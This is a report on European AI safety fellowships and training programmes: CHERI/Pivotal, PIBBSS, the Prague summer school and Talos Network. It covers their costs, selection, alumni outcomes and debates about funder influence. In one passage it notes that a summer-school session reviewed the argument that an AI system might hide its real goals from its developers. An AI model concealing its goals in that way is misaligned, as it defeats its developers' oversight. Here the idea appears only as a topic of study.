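BlueDot's $4,800 was enough for five meet-ups in Poland. A research fellowship costs far more because it has to pay fellows, and often house them, while they are away from other work for two or three months. The two best-documented attempts in continental Europe both have Swiss roots. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran a fellowship for three summers before moving it to London. PIBBSS, which received its first large grant through Effective Altruism Switzerland, brought its fellows to Prague.

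### Three summers in Switzerland

Naomi Nederlof founded CHERI to draw students into work on existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future that included pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a grant of $34,064 for the first programme, six weeks of research for students in Switzerland. The fund's evaluator thought it risky because CHERI still had to find some of its advisers and because many promising Swiss students might have attended other competitive summer programmes anyway. Demand from abroad was higher than expected, and CHERI opened the programme to students elsewhere in Europe.

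In 2022 the fellowship lasted eight weeks and paid CHF 6,000. Applicants submitted either a one-page project proposal or five possible research questions. Shortlisted applicants had an interview and took a reasoning test that included a short essay. The staff then matched fellows with mentors from their network, taking the fellows' preferences into account. Fellows could work remotely for most of the summer, but everyone met for the first week and the last weekend.

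About 80 people applied to CHERI's fellowship and 21 took part, or roughly one in four. Similar programmes at Stanford and Cambridge took about one in ten and one in 27. Nederlof said that CHERI had chosen some people who knew little about existential risk because more committed applicants could probably have found a place elsewhere. Most of these newcomers had heard about the fellowship through Swiss university newsletters.

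In a joint survey that summer, the three programmes asked their fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 80% at the start and did not rise. CHERI's fellows gave lower figures and changed their minds more. Four became much less likely to choose such a career, but the largest increase in any of the programmes was also at CHERI. Recruiting newcomers seems to have given CHERI more room to change people's plans in both directions. The evidence is thin, though, because the organisers could match the first and last answers of only 25 of the 78 fellows.

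The survey also found that fully remote fellows finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about ten for fellows who spent at least part of the summer together. Fellows who were together for part of the summer did nearly as well as those who were together throughout. But almost all of CHERI's fellows were partly in person and almost all of Cambridge's were fully in person, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the programme.

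CHERI's 2023 fellows spent eight weeks in Geneva, from 3 July to 27 August, doing research full-time in a shared office with access to the UN library. CHERI offered $5,500, free accommodation, help with travel costs, and talks and workshops by researchers from around Europe. It chose Geneva partly for its policy organisations and was especially keen to attract people interested in governance. The application took no more than an hour and a half and was followed by a 20-minute interview. Only students and people who had graduated within the past year could apply.

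| Programme | Where fellows worked | Length | Applicants | Fellows | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI 2022 | Mostly remotely | 8 weeks | About 80 | 21 | CHF 6,000 |
| CHERI 2023 | Geneva | 8 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | $5,500 and free housing |
| PIBBSS 2022 | Remotely, with an optional office in Prague | 12 weeks | Unknown | 20 | $3,000 a month |
| PIBBSS 2023 | Remotely, then Prague for six weeks | 3 months | Unknown | 18 | Unknown; free housing in Prague |
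| Pivotal 2026 | London | 9 weeks | Unknown | About 25 | £6,000–8,000, plus £2,000 for housing and travel |

### Why the fellowship moved to London

In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research. Nederlof moved into an advisory role, and Tobias Häberli, who had run CHERI's programmes, became co-director with Tilman Räuker, a former research manager at the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. The fourth fellowship moved to London, where it ran from 1 July to 30 August, but the rest of the organisation did not move.

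A reader of the announcement asked whether choosing London over Geneva was wise. The reader noted that London offered more contacts and better access to mentors, but already had similar programmes nearby, while mainland Europe had few. Häberli largely agreed with these pros and cons. Pivotal Research explained that it chose London mainly because Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on catastrophic risks, which left fellows in Geneva with few other researchers to talk to. Access to mentors mattered less, because the organisers expected fellows to meet most of them by video call in either city.

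Pivotal Research's fellowship used to run once each summer in Switzerland, but it held four rounds in London between July 2024 and April 2026. Fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with Apollo Research, BlueDot and others. The fellowship also narrowed its subject from catastrophic risks in general to AI safety, including the use of AI in biology. In 2025 Pivotal introduced what it calls a "mentor-first" approach to selecting fellows.

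Most fellows now write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* lists a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and travel, and at least £2,500 for computing power. That comes to about £260,000 to £310,000 a round for 25 fellows, before staff, office and meal costs.

According to the same advert, about 70% of recent fellows received funded extensions of up to six months. But Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow*, an advert on Harvard's careers site, gives 70% as the share of extension applicants who received one. If 18 out of 25 fellows applied, for example, about 13 would have received an extension, or half the cohort. Even that would be an advantage over a fellowship that ends in August with no extensions.

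### Prague's summer school

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School is a four-day course in Prague for researchers, PhD students and talented younger students. It assumes that participants already understand current machine learning, and it focuses more on ways of thinking about alignment than on the latest results. The first school was in 2018, and the organisers have held it every July since 2024. They planned the sixth for 13–16 July 2026.

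The 2026 programme included a review of how well older arguments for AI risk have held up, such as the argument that a system might hide its real goals from its developers. Other sessions covered how companies shape a model's behaviour after its initial training and what alignment means when many AI systems and human institutions interact. The school mixes lectures with smaller workshops, panels and time to plan projects.

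The school is easier to get into than a fellowship. The organisers assess applications as they arrive, and in 2025 they still had places in late June, a month before the school began. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records that the Long-Term Future Fund supported that year's school, for 120 participants, through the Czech association Epistea.

### PIBBSS and its Prague residency

The Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) fellowship pairs people who study brains, evolution, economies or the law with an alignment researcher for about three months. Its founders believed that such people know things about intelligent behaviour that could help make AI safe, but had no obvious way into the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) lists $305,000 for the programme. If that covered the whole first round, it came to about $15,000 for each of 20 fellows,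 including a $9,000 stipend.

The first fellows, in 2022, included philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists, biologists and economists. Before the fellowship, they joined a six-week reading group on AI risk. They then had weekly check-ins, a talk about every two weeks and two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague, which the organisers timed to fall next to the summer school. Fellows could also work from an office in Prague.

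PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress and that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Their lack of prior knowledge is reasonable evidence of that effect, since a biologist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to take it up unprompted. But the effect is only useful if the fellows stay in the field, and the organisers said it was too early to tell whether they would. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

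The main disappointment was how little the fellows published. The organisers partly blamed academic careers, because fellows tended to aim for papers, which take a long time, when a forum post would have brought feedback sooner. People without much research experience struggled, as did those who tried to apply ideas from their own discipline to current AI systems without knowing enough machine learning.

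In 2023 the organisers changed the programme to fix some of this. They chose fellows with about three more years of research experience on average. The 18 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then lived in Prague for six weeks and shared an office at the FixedPoint coworking space. Each wrote reports on their project's goals and progress at the start, middle and end. The summer finished with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

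PIBBSS was much happier with the research that year. One fellow had studied army ants and used that knowledge to ask what groups of language models might be able to do that a single model can't. Another wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages in the Prague office. The fellowship had only 11 mentors, some of whom took two fellows, and the organisers let a few experienced people work without a mentor.

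### A law professor's summer

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, joined the 2023 fellowship to study how tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Weil began with the reading group and a first report, which had to include a "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagine that a project has failed and ask why. The fellowship led to a published paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

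Weil's framework has two main parts. The first is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim must prove carelessness, which is difficult when nobody has settled what careful development of advanced AI looks like.

The second is punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of an accident costing €10 million and a 0.01% chance of a disaster costing €100 billion. The expected cost is €1 million for the accident and €10 million for the disaster. But the disaster would bankrupt the developer, so the threat of a lawsuit over it would not deter the developer. If a court added €100 million to the damages for the accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by €10 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster,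 and the developer would have a reason to prevent both.

A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is difficult. If the true chance in this example were 0.001%, the right addition would be €10 million, and the court would have charged ten times too much.

The organisers counted the project among the year's highlights and credited the fellowship with helping a law professor move into AI safety. The professor would probably have written a paper that summer anyway, so the fellowship's main effect was to change the paper's topic, a valuable change and the kind PIBBSS hoped for. At least one other fellow submitted no written work.

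### Why fellowships are harder to keep than bootcamps

The 2023 Prague residency needed 756 nights of accommodation for 18 people over six weeks, while an ML4Good bootcamp for 20 needs about 160. The residency also needed desks throughout, and organising the whole fellowship took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. A bootcamp can rent a country house for eight days, bring in a teacher, and do the same in another country the following month.

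Stipends add to the cost. PIBBSS paid $3,000 a month in 2022, and CHERI's $5,500 total works out at about the same monthly rate. Few people could give up a summer's earnings without that money. London employers also push stipends up. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers fellows on its *Summer Research Fellowship* to work from its London office, where it usually pays them £4,925 a month, but they have to find their own housing.

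Mentors are scarce everywhere, so if they meet fellows by video, a programme in Geneva is not much worse off than one in London. But a mentor who spent a week in Prague in 2023 wanted more time there with the fellows, and time in person is harder to arrange in a city where the mentor doesn't already work.

CHERI helped fellows from outside Europe get short-stay Schengen visas, which allow up to 90 days in any 180. An eight-week stay in Geneva fits within that limit, but a six-month extension like Pivotal's would not. The move to post-Brexit London made things harder for EU citizens, who can work in Switzerland with little paperwork, though the Center on Long-Term Risk expects to sponsor temporary visas for most successful international applicants.

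### Should a fellowship move to a hub?

Fellows have good reason to prefer London. Someone who finishes a project at LISA can have lunch with people from several possible employers, and can keep working near them if they get an extension. In Geneva, a fellow who wanted to continue in AI safety would probably have had to leave. LASR Labs, another training programme at LISA, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but the programme is very selective, so this is weak evidence for the benefits of being in London.

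Häberli also argued that CHERI's experience suggested a fellowship on its own is a poor way to build a new hub, because it is seasonal and can't keep people for long. This is persuasive for Geneva, since twenty people who arrive in July and leave in August don't create jobs that last beyond the summer.

The main argument against moving is that a London fellowship would have less counterfactual effect, because it competes with ERA, MATS and LASR Labs for many of the same applicants, some of whom would have got a place on one of those programmes anyway. The 2022 survey suggests that this mattered less at the time, when fellows mostly said they would otherwise have taken an internship outside the field, studied or done research on their own, or done nothing for their careers that summer. London has many more programmes now. The newcomers CHERI reaches through Swiss university newsletters are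 also less likely to hear about a fellowship in London or to move there for one.

Häberli's argument is also weaker in cities that have a permanent research group. In Prague, Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at the Center for Theoretical Study, according to PAIR, a summer camp he used to direct. PIBBSS lists the group among the places where its alumni have worked, so at least one former PIBBSS fellow found work with a group that Prague already had. Geneva could not offer this in the same way.

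AI Safety South Africa led a cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town with the University of Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The foundation provided funding and research oversight, and the organisers used PIBBSS's methods. PIBBSS then chose Cape Town for its own first winter fellowship, due to run from November 2026 to February 2027. A city far from any hub can therefore host a fellowship if a local group, a university and an outside funder share the work. Keeping the fellows afterwards is harder, and it is too early to tell whether they will stay in Cape Town.

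Pivotal does not appear to have published a comparison of its Swiss and London fellows, which would be the most direct evidence on whether the move succeeded. Häberli said in 2024 that the organisation was considering future projects outside the hubs because it saw value in diversity.

### What ran on the continent in 2025 and 2026

Short courses were the clearest activity in these two years. Besides the Prague school, a four-day course called A2S2 ran in Copenhagen in January 2026. It covered AI alignment, mental health and trustworthy AI, and was open to early-career researchers from Denmark and abroad. It was worth 2.5 credits, which normally means at least 60 hours of work, so participants must have done a good deal outside the four days. Credits make it easier for PhD students to justify such a course to their supervisors.

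Paid residencies are harder to trace. It is unclear whether PIBBSS held its summer cohorts in Prague in 2025 and 2026. In Germany, SAIGE's online incubator avoids office and housing costs. The 2022 survey suggests that online programmes lose some of the benefit of meeting in person, but that a week or two together might recover much of it.

### Reading courses that are called fellowships

The Lisbon AI Safety Hub's Foundations of AI Safety Fellowship lasts eight weeks, as CHERI's did, but has a different purpose. *Lisbon AI Safety Hub Foundations of AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (Mercy, 2026) describes an in-person programme for students and working professionals. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* summarises it as a discussion-based introduction to the risks and governance of advanced AI and ways to contribute. Applications closed on 30 September 2026.

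This format is much closer to AI Safety Collab's than to CHERI's. A CHERI fellow who worked 40 hours a week did 320 hours of paid research, while someone who spends five hours a week on reading and discussion for eight weeks does 40 hours in total. Both can put "eight-week AI safety fellowship" on a CV, so an employer needs to ask whether the person had a mentor and what they wrote.

The name can also mislead applicants. An engineer might rule out the Lisbon course, thinking they would have to leave their job for two months, or apply hoping for a stipend. But a beginners' course may well suit Lisbon better than a paid fellowship at this stage. AISafety.com's directory listed no active university group in Portugal in March 2026, and people who take the course can stay in Lisbon and keep meeting afterwards.

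## Fellowships that place Europeans in EU policy work

The Talos Fellowship began in 2022 under another name. Like the Lisbon course, it starts with weekly reading and discussion. Fellows then spend a week in Brussels, and many go on to a paid placement of four to six months at a think tank or similar organisation.

### From Training for Good to Talos

Cillian Crosson founded Training for Good in 2021 through the Charity Entrepreneurship incubator. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022) invited EU citizens, mainly recent graduates and students near the end of their degrees, to start careers regulating AI and other new technologies. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first round, and CHERI gave advice. Thirty-two people applied. According to Longterm Wiki, the grant covered about ten trainees, so probably about a third of applicants got in.

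Those first fellows could choose between two tracks. One placed them for about three months with a host such as The Future Society or the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), both think tanks. The other paid them a stipend for one month while they applied for jobs in the European Commission or party politics, and offered CV feedback and practice interviews.

By September 2024, the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2024) was advertising the programme as the Talos Fellowship, with a new option to specialise in international AI governance. Conrad explains in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Training for Good had split in two. Talos Network took over the policy fellowship, and Tarbell took over the work with journalists. Each organisation had a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024.

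| | 2022 | 2023 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time in Brussels | 1 week | 2 separate weeks | 1 week |
| Placement | About 3 months | About 5 months | 4–6 months |
| Monthly stipend on placement | €1,250–1,750 | €1,750–2,250 | €2,000 in 2024; later rate unclear |
| Who could apply | EU citizens | EU citizens with a degree | Graduates, with a strong preference for EU citizens |

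### Getting in

Talos Network (2024) reported nearly 1,000 applications for the spring 2025 round of its fellowship. Mason-Williams, a doctoral student in that round, puts the cohort at 20 in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, which implies an acceptance rate of about 2%. Mason-Williams remembers "thousands of applicants", but the organisers are the better source because they had the list. By either count, the fellowship is far more selective than ML4Good's bootcamps, which accept about one applicant in seven.

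The selection for spring 2026 had four stages, according to EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)*. Applicants first sent a CV and short essay answers, which took less than an hour. Shortlisted applicants did a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview. Talos staff then interviewed the remaining candidates live and made offers. Some fellows also interviewed with a possible host, and anyone whom no host accepted could still do the training.

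Talos probably automates the interview to save staff time. Interviewing each of 1,000 applicants for an hour would take one staff member about 25 working weeks, and Talos holds two rounds a year.

Talos prefers EU citizens because many of the most important posts in EU institutions are closed to everyone else. A Brazilian or British candidate could do the placement well and still be ineligible for a post at the Commission.

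### What the training covers

The online course starts with the risks of advanced AI, then turns to ways of regulating it and to the EU's other digital laws, such as the Digital Services Act. It then covers Europe's attempts to build its own AI industry, national security, international bodies, and the effects of AI on jobs and economic concentration. Each fellow also writes a policy brief for publication. Speakers in the spring 2025 round included Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

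The weekly topics are nearly all about the content of policy. Fellows learn more about how Brussels works during their week there, when they do role-playing exercises and hear from people who design, explain and implement policy. Past guests have included officials from the Commission and Parliament and policy leads from AI companies. In late 2024 Talos put the cost of the week at $60,000, or about $3,000 for each of 20 fellows. A year later it told donors that €1,000 would support one fellow's attendance, which probably covers travel and accommodation but not the event itself.

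People who only want the reading can get much of it free from ENAIS's Deep Dive course, or in condensed form from ML4Good's governance track, but neither leads to a placement.

Talos has also begun to recruit people with at least ten years' experience, through a Policy Leaders Programme it planned to launch in 2026. Opportunities for Youth (2026) lists what seems to be this programme, with online sessions every Thursday from 10 September to 22 October and a week in Brussels in early October. It takes about ten hours a week and fits around a full-time job, except during the week in Brussels.

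### How EU institutions hire

The Commission fills most of its permanent posts through open competitions. A competition can take a year or more, and those who pass join a reserve list from which departments may or may not recruit. Departments also hire temporary and contract agents for fixed terms, and advertise those posts as needed. Graduates can apply for a five-month paid traineeship, which the Commission offers twice a year. Talos doesn't control any of these routes, so it can't give anyone a job in an EU institution.

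A fellowship can change who applies and how much they know when they do. An engineer in Porto may never hear that the AI Office has opened a call for contract agents, or may not know what the hiring unit does. Training for Good argued in 2022 that getting into Brussels was the hard part, and that many good candidates never applied because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice in writing applications. A fellow on placement hears about vacancies from colleagues and has recent, relevant work to describe in an interview.

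The hosts are often close to the institutions too. One of them is the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became co-chair of the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The forum brings outside organisations together with the Commission to discuss how the Act is working. A newcomer could also meet some of these people at the Brussels AGI Collective's evening talks, but six months of work leads to a stronger recommendation than a conversation there.

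### One path through the programme

Applications for Talos's spring 2026 round closed on 25 October 2025, and Talos made its decisions in December. The online course ran from 28 January to 18 March, and fellows could take it alongside a degree or a job. They were in Brussels from 21 to 27 March, and their six-month, full-time placements ran from April to October. The whole process took about a year.

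The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took three fellows from an earlier round. Its *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) introduces Zoe Kratira, who had a technical background in machine learning and joined the advanced AI team to work on AI safety and EU policy. Jonathan Jacqueminet, who had studied economics and public policy, joined the same team. Thomas van Damme, who had measured how well people resist misinformation at the University of Antwerp, went to work on scenarios of future AI development. Talos paid for all three placements.

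After a placement, a fellow may stay with the host, move to another think tank, or apply for a fixed-term post at the AI Office. Talos says many placements become full-time jobs, but nobody appears to have published an account of a named fellow's path from placement to the Commission.

### Who pays

In late 2025, a six-month junior placement cost €20,000 and a 12-month senior placement cost €50,000, according to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. At the 2024 stipend of €2,000 a month, a junior fellow would receive €12,000 of the €20,000. The rest may be payroll costs, since one of Talos's funders describes the fellowship as offering employment.

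Talos's 2026 budget was €2.5 million, or about €50,000 for each of the roughly 50 people it trains in a year. That overstates the cost of the original fellowship, because the budget also pays for the new programme for senior people. Even so, a place costs more than 30 times as much as one at an average ML4Good bootcamp.

The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the 2023 round. Since then, most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2025) records $461,069 for two rounds and running costs, and Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records another $662,378. Good Ventures lists two more grants totalling $1,493,840. These grants total about $2.6 million.

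Dependence on one funder nearly stopped the programme. In late 2024 Talos had money only until January 2025 and warned that it might have to pause. It also needed a new chief executive, because Crosson was leaving to run Tarbell. An appeal on Manifund that winter raised nothing. A year later Talos expected to raise 80% of its 2026 budget from previous donors and asked new ones for the remaining €500,000. One new donor, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $129,000, enough for five or six junior placements (Future of Life Institute, *Talos Network*, 2026).

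### Where fellows have gone

Talos reports that 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%, moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety between 2022 and 2025. It names some employers but does not appear to have published how many alumni went to each. The table shows what Talos told donors in its two appeals.

| Employer | Reported roles | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, including the AI Office | Full-time posts, number not given | Late 2024 and late 2025 |
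| European Parliament | None named | – |
| National governments and parliaments | UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute); unnamed national parliaments | Late 2024 and late 2025 |
| International organisations | OECD | Late 2025 |
| Think tanks and non-profits | RAND, CEPS and the Future of Life Institute, among others | Late 2024 and late 2025 |
| Companies | Founder of a start-up working on AI chip safety | Late 2024 |

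One fellow from the first two rounds also co-chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Placements during the programme have been almost entirely outside government. Talos had 17 in late 2024, all at think tanks. The 13 hosts it named a year later were think tanks and non-profits, apart from the OECD's AI policy observatory. BlueDot Stories, a podcast, says fellows have also been placed in government bodies and EU institutions, but Talos was still trying to raise money for such placements in late 2025. The podcast's description may include jobs that alumni found afterwards.

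It is harder to tell how many people were still in policy a year after their placement ended. Talos doesn't say whether the 58 roles include placements it paid for, or whether someone who took a policy job in 2023 and left in 2024 is still counted. Some alumni had also finished too recently to have a one-year result. Talos had 66 graduates in late 2024, so at least 17 of the 83 finished after that. If all 17 were among the 58 successes, then 41 of the earlier 66 had moved into the field, or 62%. If none of them were, the figure would be 88%. Both rates are high, but neither measures how many people stayed in the field.

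The figure of 83 is also lower than expected, since Talos trains more than 40 people a year and the same appeal mentions an alumni network of over 100. Leaving out fellows who were still on placement would be reasonable, because they haven't had time to find a job. But if Talos left out people who didn't answer a survey, the true rate may be below 60%.

Talos cites a 2025 survey of employers by 80,000 Hours that ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. The survey is good evidence that employers like the fellows, but many of those employers received fellows without paying for them.

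### Whose view of AI risk the money supports

Critics object that foundations worried about an AI catastrophe are paying to put like-minded people near the officials who enforce the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's priorities were gaining influence. The rival tradition, which Bertuzzi calls AI ethics, focuses on human rights. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models urgently need rules.

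The disagreement matters because the AI Office can't pursue everything. The European Commission has the power to test general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and impose sanctions, but each test for one danger, such as loss of control, leaves less staff time for another, such as discrimination.

Talos's early recruitment gives the critics some support. The 2022 announcement said the programme aimed to help "EAs" (effective altruists) play an important role in shaping European technology policy. The spring 2026 advert has no such language and lists knowledge of AI, persistence and clear communication as requirements. Hosts now include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Markets Institute, neither of which grew out of effective altruism. Fellows who spend six months there will hear other views about which harms matter most.

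It is also unclear how much Talos contributed to the situation Bertuzzi describes. Talos says that some alumni work at the AI Office, but not how many or in which unit, and people with links to effective altruism can get jobs there without a fellowship. In June 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that most staff in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

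Defenders can also point out that the AI industry has far greater resources than a programme of 50 fellows a year. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, found that the EU's rules share responsibility for safety with large technology companies and risk regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they regulate.

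That comparison has limits, though, because a colleague helps draft documents for years, while an official can forget a meeting by the following week. The safety unit has a little over 40 staff, so ten people with a shared outlook would make up nearly a quarter of it.

The same argument has taken place in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticised the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows have worked in federal departments and congressional committees, some on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. Talos's fellows are further from power because they mostly work for think tanks, but their association with effective altruism may still come to harm them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026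 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI's risks.

Talos told donors that European governments and think tanks can be wary of staff funded by a single American donor, and that some have rules against it. So it wanted €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government institutions. The Future of Life Institute's grant does little to solve this problem, since the institute is also American and shares the concern about catastrophe. According to NEWS.am, the institute has had a lobbying office in Brussels since 2021 and worked on the AI Act. It is also one of Talos's hosts.

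Like Talos, the most influential Brussels think tanks take American money. They get a third of their funding from US sources, including technology companies, according to an investigation summarised in Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* responded by calling for clear disclosure of funders and conflicts of interest. Talos names its main funder openly, but the Centre for Future Generations told readers only that Talos had funded its three fellows. Readers of their work would have to look up Talos to find out where the money came from. One line in each publication naming Talos's main funder would fix this.

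### Whether fellows needed the help

A reader of the late 2025 appeal asked whether Talos fellows reduce catastrophic risk more than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos had not listed this among its uncertainties, although it affects the whole case for the programme.

Some fellows would probably have entered EU policy work without a fellowship. Talos accepts about one applicant in 50, and many successful applicants have a master's degree or a PhD. Van Damme had completed another fellowship before joining the Centre for Future Generations. Marcel Mir of AI Safety Camp reached Brussels without a Talos placement.

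The case that fellowships have a real effect is stronger for people from technical fields. A machine learning engineer has well-paid alternatives and may not know that policy jobs for engineers exist. Talos applied similar reasoning to its senior programme, since someone with ten years' experience is less likely to take an internship to change careers. Talos admits it has not tested whether experienced people achieve more than beginners, or achieve it faster.

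Talos may be the best-placed programme on the continent to measure its own effect. With nearly 1,000 applicants for 20 places, dozens of candidates must reach the live interview each round and narrowly miss out. Talos has their names and CVs, and could check two years later how many work in AI policy. If 70% of fellows and 50% of these candidates did, the fellowship would have brought in about four extra people per round. That would be a respectable result, though far fewer than the 14 fellows working in the field. Talos does not appear to have published such a comparison.

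### More graduates than posts

The AI Office had just over 140 staff in June 2026, and Talos trains more people each year than the office's safety unit employs. Talos hopes to have moved more than 200 people into AI policy careers by 2030, so few of them can end up at the AI Office, even if all are well qualified.

The number of posts may grow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October that enforcement of the Act was slow and under-resourced, and the obvious remedy is to hire more people. Alumni can also work for national regulators, the OECD or companies that have to comply with the Act. For now, the employers Talos names are mostly think tanks and non-profits, many of which also depend on grants. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, it could end both the fellowship and some of the jobs fellows move into.

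### Other ways in

A Commission traineeship places a graduate inside the institution and lasts about as long as a Talos placement. The EU pays for it, so the funder is unlikely to be controversial. But the trainee competes with graduates of every subject, can't count on a place in the AI Office, and gets no training in AI policy first. The traineeship is better for someone who wants to know how the Commission works, while someone who already knows they want to work on AI would probably learn more at a specialist think tank.

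The *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law) 2025* (2025) offered lawyers €1,200 a week for 8 to 12 weeks (€9,600 to €14,400 in total) of mentored research on EU law and the AI Act. Fellows worked remotely except for one week in Brussels or Cambridge. Per month, that is more than twice what a Talos placement paid in 2024, but fellows produce legal research and have little daily contact with people in Brussels.

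Campaigners on other subjects have also adopted the placement model. *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians*, published in The European, describes fellowships that move private-sector professionals into organisations working on food policy, tobacco control and tax. Most of the first European cohort, which finished in early 2025, stayed in the field, and several took permanent jobs. Private-sector professionals who had never worked in tobacco control were less likely to enter that field without a fellowship than Talos applicants with AI policy degrees were to enter theirs, so a retention rate similar to Talos's would be better evidence that the programme made a difference.

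## Where alumni go and what the programmes can prove

Talos Network reports that 58 of 83 alumni are in AI policy and safety roles, which appears to be the only multi-year placement rate that a continental programme has published. The table also shows what other programmes have published, including BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, which ran from Britain, and MATS for comparison. "Missing" means the programme does not appear to have published the figure.

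| Programme | Participants | Followed up | Response rate | In AI safety work | Employers | Country of work | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab, Germany, 2023–24 | 123 | 26, by survey | 21% | Missing (career plans only) | Missing | Missing | 25–50%, by respondents' own account |
| ML4Good | About 400 by 2026 | First 36, by the organisers | Missing | 16 of 36 "highly involved" in 2023 | Named, without numbers | Missing | 7.4 full-time equivalents from the first 36 |
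| AI Safety Camp | 249 by the 2024 assessment | 24 by survey, 101 through publications | 10% for the survey | 17 of 24, including side projects | Named, with numbers | Missing | 5–10% of participants |
| Berlin retreat, 2023 | 67 | 36, by survey | 54% | Missing | Missing | Missing | Rough, by respondents' own account |
| Dutch student groups | 162 finished a course | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
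| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | 12 of 20, in the organisers' judgement |
| Pivotal, formerly CHERI | About 25 a round | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Talos | 83 | Missing | Missing | 58 (70%) | Named, without numbers | Missing | Missing |
| BlueDot, 2022 (UK) | 342 | All, by online search and a survey | Missing | 123 (36%) | Missing | Missing | Most of 20 people (6%) |
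| MATS, first four rounds (US) | About 157 | 72, by survey | 46% | 78% of respondents | Some named | Missing | Respondents' own estimates |

None of these programmes has published the countries where its alumni work. The shares of alumni working in AI safety are hard to compare because each programme defines that work differently. MATS counts independent researchers, and ML4Good's "highly involved" group included people who were still studying.

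### How many enter the field

Surveys show high shares of alumni working on AI safety, but many alumni don't respond. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, 17 of the 24 respondents worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, which is 71% of respondents and 7% of all 249 past participants. For MATS, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but the share would fall to 36% if none of the non-respondents were.

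Arb looked up the publications of 101 participants and found that 48 had published on AI or AI safety. However, some had done so before the camp, and a paper on AI may have nothing to do with safety.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 67 from Pivotal, 62 from Talos and 31 from PIBBSS. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

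Clay calls this result directional. Clay made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of AI safety work, and two readers were surprised by it. It is probably too high, because some of the 647 were still on their fellowships and people who left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

A job at an AI company may have little to do with safety. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked outside the safety teams at the companies building the most advanced models. MATS counted one of its 72 respondents as working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), and two more replied too late to be included.

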